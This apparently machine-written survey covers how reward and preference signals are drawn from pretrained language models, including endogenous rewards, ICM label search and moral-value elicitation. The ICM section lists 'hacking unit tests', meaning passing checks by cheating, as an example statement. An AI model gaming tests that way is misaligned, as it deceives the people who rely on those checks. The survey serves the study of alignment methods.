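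## Reading a reward from a pretrained model's own probabilities

Unlike DPO's implicit reward, the endogenous reward of Li and colleagues can rank answers before any preference training. For a whole answer, it is the answer's log-probability under the model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The justification for calling this a reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning and is the strongest theoretical argument that pretraining already supplies a reward model.

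### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward. If a driver keeps taking the longer road along the coast, one might infer that the driver values the view. The method assumes that the person observed, called the expert, is good at getting what they want. For a language model, the behaviour is the training text and the experts are the people who wrote it.

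Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice by looking for the reward under which the expert does best against the strongest competitor:

$$\max_r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

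As before, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far and $a_t$ is the next token. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is larger when the competitor spreads its choices more evenly, so the competitor gets a bonus for variety. The bonus can have any positive weight, which here is 1. With this bonus, a reward of zero explains ordinary text poorly, because a competitor writing random tokens would get the full bonus and easily beat the expert.

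### From next-token training to a reward

Li and colleagues use a version of this method called inverse soft-Q learning, which searches for a Q-function instead of a reward.

1. For any given reward, the strongest competitor picks tokens with a softmax over the Q-values, which here include the entropy bonus. Its total from the prompt onwards is $V(s_1)$, where $V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$.
2. A token's Q-value is its own reward plus the value of the text it leads to. The reward is therefore $r(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, and finding the best Q-function also finds the best reward.
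3. Substituting this into the objective gives the expert's average of $\sum_t[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})]$, minus $V(s_1)$. The value at the end of the text is zero, so one can pair each remaining $V$ with the token chosen at that point:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

4. The difference $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$ is the logarithm of a softmax probability. The objective is therefore the log-probability of the expert's text, which is what next-token training maximises.

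A model that has fully minimised its next-token loss has therefore also solved this inverse reinforcement learning problem, and its logits are the Q-values. Work on token-level DPO had already shown that any model's logits are optimal Q-values for some reward. The new result is that one such reward best explains the training text.

Putting the logits into the formula from the second step gives the endogenous reward of a token. Summed over an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate values cancel:

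$$\hat r(s_t,a_t)=\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

All answers to a prompt share the term $V(x)$, so the endogenous reward ranks them by probability alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\pi(y_1)/(\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2))$. For example, if writers produce one answer three times as often as another, readers comparing the two would choose it three times as often.

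The rewards of single tokens are less well defined. Adding the same number to all the logits at one position leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but changes $V$ at that position. Next-token training therefore determines how whole answers to a prompt compare in reward, but not how much reward each token contributes.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about how much errors in the model's probabilities affect the reward. Both assume that the experts' policy, $\pi_E$, maximizes the true reward plus the entropy bonus. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between $\log\pi_E$ and $\log\pi$ for any token in any context, and let $H$ be the answer's length in tokens.

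The first theorem concerns predictions of which answer people prefer:

$$\big|P_{\text{true}}(y_1\succ y_2)-P_{\text{endogenous}}(y_1\succ y_2)\big|\le\frac{H\epsilon}{2}$$

Each answer's log-probability is off by at most $H\epsilon$, so the difference between two answers' log-probabilities is off by at most $2H\epsilon$. The slope of the logistic function is at most $1/4$, which gives the bound.

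The guarantee is weak for answers of ordinary length. With 200 tokens and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the bound is 1, but any two probabilities differ by at most 1 anyway. To guarantee a prediction within five percentage points, the model would have to match the writers' probability for every token to within about 0.05%. Rare tokens make this unrealistic. If writers use a token once in a billion times and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, $\epsilon$ is at least 6.9.

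The second theorem bounds how much true reward two policies lose relative to the experts. The bound grows with $H^2\epsilon$ for the original model, where $H$ is the length of the answer, and with $H\epsilon$ for a policy that reinforcement learning has optimised for the endogenous reward. Doubling the length of answers therefore quadruples the first bound but only doubles the second.

The difference comes from compounding errors. When a model imitates text one token at a time, a small mistake can put it in a context unlike its training text, where it may make larger mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores complete answers, so it can penalise a token that leads to mistakes later. However, both results are upper limits on the loss, so the lower one doesn't prove that the actual loss is smaller. Repeating the process would change nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the endogenous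 reward.

### Did the writers aim at what people prefer?

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explicitly states the assumption on which the theorems depend, that the training data are near-optimal demonstrations by experts. This is always true for *some* reward, because any way of writing is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probability. The theorems are relevant to human preferences only if people would judge a model's answers by the same reward as the writers'.

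That assumption is reasonable for supervised fine-tuning, where people write answers that are meant to be good, but much less so for pretraining text. People write web pages to sell things, win arguments and amuse their friends, and much of what they write doesn't answer a question at all. If half of those pages assert a misconception, the endogenous reward for the misconception will be about as high as for the truth.

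In the example with answers A, B and C, the reference model's log-probabilities are $-0.693$, $-1.204$ and $-1.609$. The endogenous reward ranks A first, while the human rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank C first. The endogenous reward predicts that 29% of people prefer C to A, but 88% do. To predict 88%, the model would have to learn from people who write C 7.4 times as often as A.

In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian terms, a pretrained model's endogenous reward measures only the prior, which DPO's log-ratio removes. After preference tuning, the endogenous reward mixes the prior with what that training added.

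Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model's endogenous reward can't correct a wrong ranking of answers. If the reward is $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+1/\beta}$, which keeps the order of the answers and exaggerates the relative differences in their probabilities. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.658 with $\beta=1$, and to 0.996 with $\beta=0.1$. This helps if the most likely answer is right, but otherwise it makes a wrong answer more likely.

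### The benchmark results

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the benchmark has 1,327 prompts, of which 757 concern mathematics or code, where known answers or automatic tests settle which answer is correct. In the 129 chat prompts, the worse answer contains deliberately inserted factual errors. The remaining prompts test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look alarming. RM-Bench therefore mainly tests whether a reward model recognises correct and safe answers, and tests human taste only indirectly.

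The endogenous reward scored 70.2%. The best of the four trained models listed for comparison scored 70.1%, and a DPO model with 13 billion parameters scored 63.8%. Three methods that asked the same language model for a verdict scored between 44.2% and 64.6%.

The endogenous reward's scores varied widely between subjects. It was well ahead on chat, with 84.7%, but got only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, below three of the four trained models in both. On the hardest pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

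This result is weak evidence about pretraining because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been tuned after pretraining, and its log-probabilities reflect whatever that tuning taught it about good answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues' measurements of untuned models are a more direct test. Those models' accuracy at ranking whole answers was slightly below chance on human judgements.

The score that Li and colleagues tested also differed from the one in the theory. They gave the first token a weight of 1 and reduced the weight by 7% with each further token, down to a minimum of 0.03. In a 200-token answer, the first ten tokens carry about 40% of the total weight. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score depends partly on quantities that next-token training does not determine.

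Trained reward models have since improved a great deal. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an RM-Bench score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model about as large as the Qwen model. It lists 91.5% for its own method, which uses a 27-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The gap of more than 20 points is not a like-for-like comparison, because an endogenous reward from a newer model might also score higher. But the 2025 tie with trained reward models is no longer evidence that trained reward models are unnecessary.

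Another experiment tested whether a prompt can change which answers the endogenous reward favours. Li and colleagues used a dataset in which people in four fields prefer different answers, and put a description of one field before each question. The reward picked the academic answer 76.9% of the time with the academic description, but only 30.4% of the time with the entertainment description. Each description worked best in its own field. This flexibility is useful, though any good text predictor should have it, because academic prose is more likely after an academic introduction. The test shows that the model can match answers to a description, but a person still has to supply the description.

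The third experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the same model to supply the reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 1.4 to 10.7 points. In a sample answer from before training, the model started writing Python code and made up its output, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution.

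That example fits the theory of compounding errors, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training sharpened the model's existing preferences. Sharpening helps in mathematics if correct solutions tend to be more likely than any particular mistake. The experiment compared the trained model only with the original, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. A control with a random reward would have helped show how much of the gain came from the endogenous reward.

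An earlier study had found less in these rewards. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same link between next-token training and inverse soft-Q learning. Leaving out a discount factor, their loss for each token is

$$\lambda\big(\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)^2-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first part penalises large token rewards, which also fixes the values that next-token training leaves undetermined. The second part is the ordinary next-token loss, which is all that remains when $\lambda$ is zero.

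Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise, translate and solve mathematical problems, then checked whether the extracted rewards were higher for better answers. With $\lambda=0$, the rank correlations ranged from $-0.05$ to 0.04, so the rewards contained almost no information about quality. With a positive $\lambda$ and some of the model's own answers mixed into training, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. The correlations compare answers to different prompts, so the prompt term $V(x)$ may have hidden some of the signal when $\lambda=0$. Even so, the regularised method needed more than next-token training to produce an informative reward.

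### Asking the model for a verdict

Another way to get a preference from a model's probabilities is to ask it to judge each answer. *IPO*, the 2025 paper on language models as preference classifiers, shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is good, and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The answer with the higher share for "Yes" is preferred. Li and colleagues treat this as a special case of the endogenous reward, in which the text being scored is the single word "Yes". In practice it is a different test, because the model can give "Yes" a high probability even when the answer itself is unlikely as text.

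The results differ between pretrained and tuned models. On RM-Bench, six pretrained models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters scored 40% to 58% on chat, 49% to 55% on code and 45% to 53% on mathematics, where 50% is chance. Tuning raised the chat score of Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the family that Li and colleagues used, from 57.1% to 68.7%, but raised its code and mathematics scores by only 2 and 6 points.

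Pretrained models did much better on some safety questions, but the results varied by model. Qwen2.5-7B scored above 97% both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 82% on the harmless requests but only 32% on the harmful ones, so it usually rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

The method also used a few labels. The researchers chose the wording of each question by testing several versions on 50 labelled pairs per category from RewardBench, another benchmark on which they then reported results. Small models were very sensitive to this wording. A pretrained model may therefore score low because of how the question is worded, even if another method would show that it can distinguish the answers.

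### Why likely text is not always good text

The plain endogenous reward favours short answers, because each additional token lowers an answer's probability or leaves it unchanged. If every token has a probability of 0.7, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of about $-36$ and one of 200 tokens has about $-71$. The shorter answer therefore gets a much higher reward, regardless of what either contains. Giving later tokens less weight, as in the RM-Bench test, reduces this bias.

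In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), a separate team, proved the same equivalence for supervised fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 example answers and trained them further with reinforcement learning. When the reward was the fine-tuned model's raw log-probability, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the fine-tuned model's in only 40% to 51% of comparisons, so the reinforcement learning had made most of the models worse.

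They then subtracted the log-probability assigned by a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. With this reward, the models won 55% to 67% of comparisons. The reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with the half-trained model as the reference. It measures what the second half of fine-tuning changed and largely removes what the model had learned in pretraining. Giving all tokens equal weight also worked better than discounting later ones.

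In longer creative writing, the problem is blandness, which Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) call triviality bias in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. If the reward for a token is its log-probability and nothing else limits the policy, the best policy always writes the most likely token, because any other choice lowers the average reward. In the three-answer example, this policy would always write A.

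Wang and colleagues asked three language models to pick out the best sentences in generated texts, and compared their rewards with those of ordinary sentences. The endogenous reward averaged $-1.11$ per token for the best sentences and $-1.08$ for the rest, so it slightly favoured the ordinary ones. Their correction compares a model before and after fine-tuning on good writing, with probabilities $\pi_b$ and $\pi_s$:

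$$\log\pi_s(a_t\mid s_t)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(a_t\mid s_t)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The constants $k$ and $\lambda$ are positive. The log-ratio rewards tokens that fine-tuning on good writing made more likely. The factor before it removes most of this bonus from tokens the model was already almost certain to write. With the correction, the best sentences averaged $-0.80$ and the others $-0.93$.

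The plain endogenous reward was still useful. It raised a fine-tuned Qwen model's score on a benchmark of long texts from 83.1 to 84.5, and the corrected version raised it to 86.3. When Wang and colleagues kept the correction but dropped the log-probability, the score fell to 76.2. Likelihood seems to keep text coherent, though it is a poor guide to which coherent text is best. Other language models judged the writing, so these scores may also reflect those models' preferences.

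A related problem in mathematics is that a familiar-looking step can be wrong. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this mimetic bias in *LC-ERD*. Their method samples 64 solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final result passes a check, and combines them into a consensus. It then penalizes steps that move the policy away from that consensus. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 46.2% before training, 53.9% with the plain endogenous reward and 65.2% with the penalty added. The gain from the plain reward supports the earlier mathematics result on a much larger model. The additional gain depends on knowing which solutions passed the check, which a solution's likelihood doesn't show.

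## Drawing preferred behaviour and judgements from pretrained models without preference labels

A pretrained model that writes poor answers, and whose likelihoods rank answers poorly, may still do much better with a little help. Researchers have tested this without preference pairs, using other help such as a few example answers, a careful prompt, or labels that the model itself produces. The first such tests measured behaviour, meaning the quality of the model's answers.

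### A thousand examples, or three

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the pretrained 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 example answers, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as the answer from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a Llama model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

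Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with users.

LIMA used no preference pairs, but human preferences still shaped its training examples. Four hundred were top-voted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers wrote another 200 in the tone they wanted from an assistant. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect.

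Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes individual tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in the answers, they gave the pretrained version the same preceding text and checked which token it ranked first. The two versions had the same top token at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's token was among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The tokens on which the two versions differed most were often stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or part of refusals and safety warnings.

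This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the pretrained model only has to continue an answer that the chat model has begun. The remaining 8% of tokens, about 16 in a 200-token answer, can also matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" near the start can turn the answer into a refusal.

If tuning mostly changes how answers begin and how they sound, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers. OpenAI's models rated the answers it produced from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The table gives the average ratings.

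| Pretrained model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Tuned version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

These scores are impressive for untuned models, but the prompt relied on earlier preference tuning. Lin and colleagues wrote its examples in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a closing summary, because people find such answers appealing. When they gave Llama 2 7B examples in a plain style, without the general instructions, it averaged only 3.18. The pretrained model could produce answers that people like once the prompt included examples of them.

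### Style, skill and the length of a program

Later tests found that the hypothesis fits style much better than skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and a second copy on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and the maths copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths copy's in 0.24%. Evidently, a judge can prefer a wrong answer written in a chatbot's style to a right answer that isn't. This weakens the earlier evidence, because LIMA and URIAL did well mainly according to judges.

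It is harder to tell whether the maths examples taught the model something or only brought it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace this question with one that has a measurable answer. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given performance when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

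Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required performance, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or weight changes it contains. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so experiments only give upper limits on it.

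A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such help, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. But pretraining can also leave an available skill hard to elicit. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with about 6 gigabytes of changes. After the developers' usual post-training, little more than a kilobyte was enough for near-peak performance, although that post-training had included the benchmark's training data.

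The study mainly tested maths, translation and following explicit instructions, so it did not measure preferences. A short program may also contain information that only people can supply, such as which quality the model should aim for.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

A pretrained model that behaves well after a few examples may still be unable to judge other answers. Wen and colleagues used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to test whether pretrained models can make such judgements. It starts with unlabelled statements such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", then searches for the True and False labels that fit together best according to the pretrained model. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels.

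The search needs a score for any set of labels. Its main part is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labelled dataset, $x_i$ a statement and $y_i$ its label. To compute one term, ICM puts all the other labelled statements into the prompt, adds $x_i$, and measures the probability the model gives to $y_i$. The sum is high when the labels follow a single rule that the model can learn from examples in the prompt.

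Labelling every statement True is also a rule, and a very easy one to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions between labels, $\mathcal{I}(D)$. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" contradict each other if both are True. The full score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability. Wen and colleagues began with $\alpha=50$ and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels.

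A dataset of 2,000 statements has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up step by step.

1. Choose eight statements, label them at random, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another statement, favouring those with a logical link to statements that already have labels. The search can also return to a labelled statement, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give the statement whichever label the model finds more likely in light of the others. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the two statements involved and keep the one with the highest score.
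4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it changes $U$ by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Because of the last step, the search can escape a poor labelling early on and becomes stricter later. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first iteration and 2% at the thousandth.

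Starting with eight labels is a compromise. With no initial labels, the model had too little context for the task and did little better than chance, while the search often got stuck if every statement started with a random label. The eight labels don't have to be right. When Wen and colleagues made all of them wrong in a test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, accuracy dropped only moderately.

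*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to look for coherent labels. It uses coherence to choose among behaviours when labels are scarce, and proves that choosing by a pretrained model's probabilities is optimal within a certain class of rules, in a worst-case and asymptotic sense. The proof compares ways of filling in missing labels, but doesn't show that the resulting labels match what people prefer.

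### Four statements about harmlessness

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements. (Unit tests are automatic checks on a program, and hacking them means passing them by cheating.)

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

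There are 16 ways to label the four statements. Statements 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must 3 and 4, so only four labellings have no contradictions. The paper gives no probabilities, so the table uses invented ones, with $\alpha=50$. Each contradictory pair counts twice, once in each order, as in the paper's formula.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
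|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third labelling marks both honesty and cheating on tests as acceptable. No simple rule connects the two, so the labels don't predict one another. The second labelling is as consistent as the first, but with the labels reversed. It scores lower because the model learned in pretraining what "harmless" means. If the statements had used "harmful" instead, the same search would have favoured the opposite labels.

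The all-True labelling gets the best score despite its contradictions because $\alpha$ gives predictability so much weight. The researchers found that maximising the score alone also left many contradictions in practice, so the search repairs contradictions before it compares scores.

### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

The most direct test of human preferences used Alpaca, a dataset of user requests with two answers each. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B on ICM's labels and tested it on 933 examples, counting the majority view of four people as correct. It scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% when fine-tuned on human labels (one person's choice per example) and 65.2% when fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o. The pretrained model scored about 50% when simply asked, no better than chance.

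With 933 test examples, each of these accuracies has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so ICM's 2.5-point lead is modest evidence that it beats human labels and better evidence that it roughly equals them. The human labels were also noisy, since each came from one annotator.

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's labels work well only because most of them are right. They added random errors to the correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. On all three benchmarks tested, Llama models did substantially better when prompted with ICM's labels than with the randomly corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model has a fairly stable concept of a better answer, but its errors are also systematic, and training on them would reinforce them.

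### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues next used ICM in place of human labels in an RLHF pipeline for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They took 5,000 pairs of outputs and had the pretrained model label which output in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". The texts were too long to fit together in one prompt, so instead of prompting the model with the other labels, the researchers split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, relabelled the remaining part, and repeated the process. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels and used it for reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes.

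On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. It also learned about 2.5 times as fast on chat. However, the scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they measure only indirectly what users would like.

ICM did less well when the two reward models were tested directly on the RewardBench benchmark. The model trained on ICM's labels averaged 79% accuracy, below the one trained on 5,000 careful human labels. The gap was largest on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on human labels reached 66% and most others were near chance. But ICM's reward model, trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs, scored 6 points higher than one trained on only 512 human labels.

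### Simpler methods and a failed replication

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods get most of the same benefit. They showed pretrained Llama models a few examples with random labels. Depending on the dataset, this closed 53% to 93% of the gap between asking the model directly and prompting it with many correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example did almost as well as several correctly labelled ones.

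A random label contains no information about which answer people prefer, so the examples can only have helped by making the task and its format clear. This is good evidence that the model could already tell better answers from worse ones to some extent. It also suggests that the near-chance results from simply asking the model were partly due to the prompt. The format in the original experiments ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number.

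The best of the simple methods uses the model's own predictions as examples for the next round and removes contradictions along the way. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap, so it is unclear how much ICM's mutual predictability score contributes beyond these two steps.

ICM proved hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on Alpaca, with settings that the original researchers confirmed, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. A user without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop. The group also found that the rule against contradictions on TruthfulQA relied on the answer key, because it showed which answers to a question had the same correct label. ICM's score of 90.9% there, close to the 92.0% with correct labels, is therefore partly an artefact. Alpaca doesn't have this problem, since the rule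 that two answers can't each be better than the other needs no answer key.

The comparison also changes with more data. When the training sets grew from the original 2,000 or so examples to their full size of roughly 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points on Alpaca and GSM8K. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and usually nothing. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size because the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. They conclude that larger sets of labels probably teach a model something new. These results suggest that, on these tasks, what a model learns in pretraining can replace the first couple of thousand labels, but further labels still help.

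### Moral judgements

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* applies ICM to moral questions, using four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One benchmark, Norm Bank, contains crowd workers' verdicts on statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On a sample of 2,024 statements, ICM's labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time for every model. These labels were more accurate than the answers of the tuned chat versions, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels.

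Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework. On everyday moral judgements, ICM raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 86% and that of Mistral 7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two experiences, both models reached only 60%, up from 52% and 49%.

These benchmarks mostly measure agreement with a particular group of people. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the ETHICS scenarios, and the dataset excludes items on which people disagreed. Some of the longer everyday cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on who behaved badly. The models' pretraining data may include such threads and their verdicts. If so, this is one plausible way human judgements enter a pretrained model, but it also makes the test easier than it looks.

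The study also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 groups of people. Pretrained models failed on 12% of the statements, chat models on 10%, and ICM's labels on 4%. Counting these failures as social bias is questionable, because many of the statements are claims about the world as it is. A model may be correct to deny that people in some country have a fair hearing in court. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said people *should* have a right.

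A last experiment compared two policies, one trained with a reward model based on ICM's labels and the other with a reward model based on human labels. The first won 71.7% of comparisons, but the main text doesn't name the judge, so this figure is hard to interpret.

### What people still have to supply

ICM can only find preferences that are salient to the model, meaning ones it readily connects with the question. It therefore failed to find a preference for poems that mention the sun when the prompt asked only which poem was better. Naming the sun in the prompt would probably have fixed this, but then a person would have supplied the preference in words instead of labels. The same problem arises with any preference peculiar to one person or organisation.

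Even for common preferences, someone has to write the criterion. In their announcement of ICM, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a task description or a "constitution" (a written set of principles), because ICM alone gives limited control over how the model behaves. They add in the paper that people must also check whether the model interprets such principles as intended.

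A clear criterion may not be enough, because another feature of the data can be more salient. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older unsupervised method, searches a model's internal activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation get confident, opposite scores. Truth has this property, but so do many other features. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS could detect whether a character in the prompt agreed with a statement instead of whether the statement was true. Wen and colleagues hoped that mutual predictability would avoid this problem.

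Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give reason for doubt in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested CCS and several other methods, including the simple one that reuses a model's predictions as examples. They did not test ICM, so the results apply to it only by analogy. In one test, a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation or tense of one solution did much less harm, probably because these features are less salient to the model.

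In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. The labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to reward political leaning more than accuracy.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the opinions, but the unsupervised methods were about equally confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the method that reuses predictions marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. These labels were coherent, but people disagree on these questions, and the model had no instruction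 to favour either side.

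## Values that models inherit from pretraining

Christian and colleagues found consistent differences between reward models that depended on which language model each one started from. If pretraining taught every model the same human preferences, models from different companies should end up with similar preferences, since they train on overlapping text from the internet.

### Freedom and love in ten reward models

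In 2025, several of the same researchers had used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language model accounted for about 27% of the variance in how much the reward models' token rankings differed.

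To measure the difference more carefully, Christian and colleagues used a word list from psychology that covers agency, which relates to individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which relates to ties with other people ("love", "family", "friendship"). They scored these words, rather than the whole vocabulary, as answers to 54 prompts. The ten reward models all came from the RewardBench leaderboard and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Six started from Llama and four from Gemma.

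Half of the prompts asked for the greatest thing ever and half for the worst. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, which is evidence that the models were not just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart and the two groups of models still overlapped a lot.

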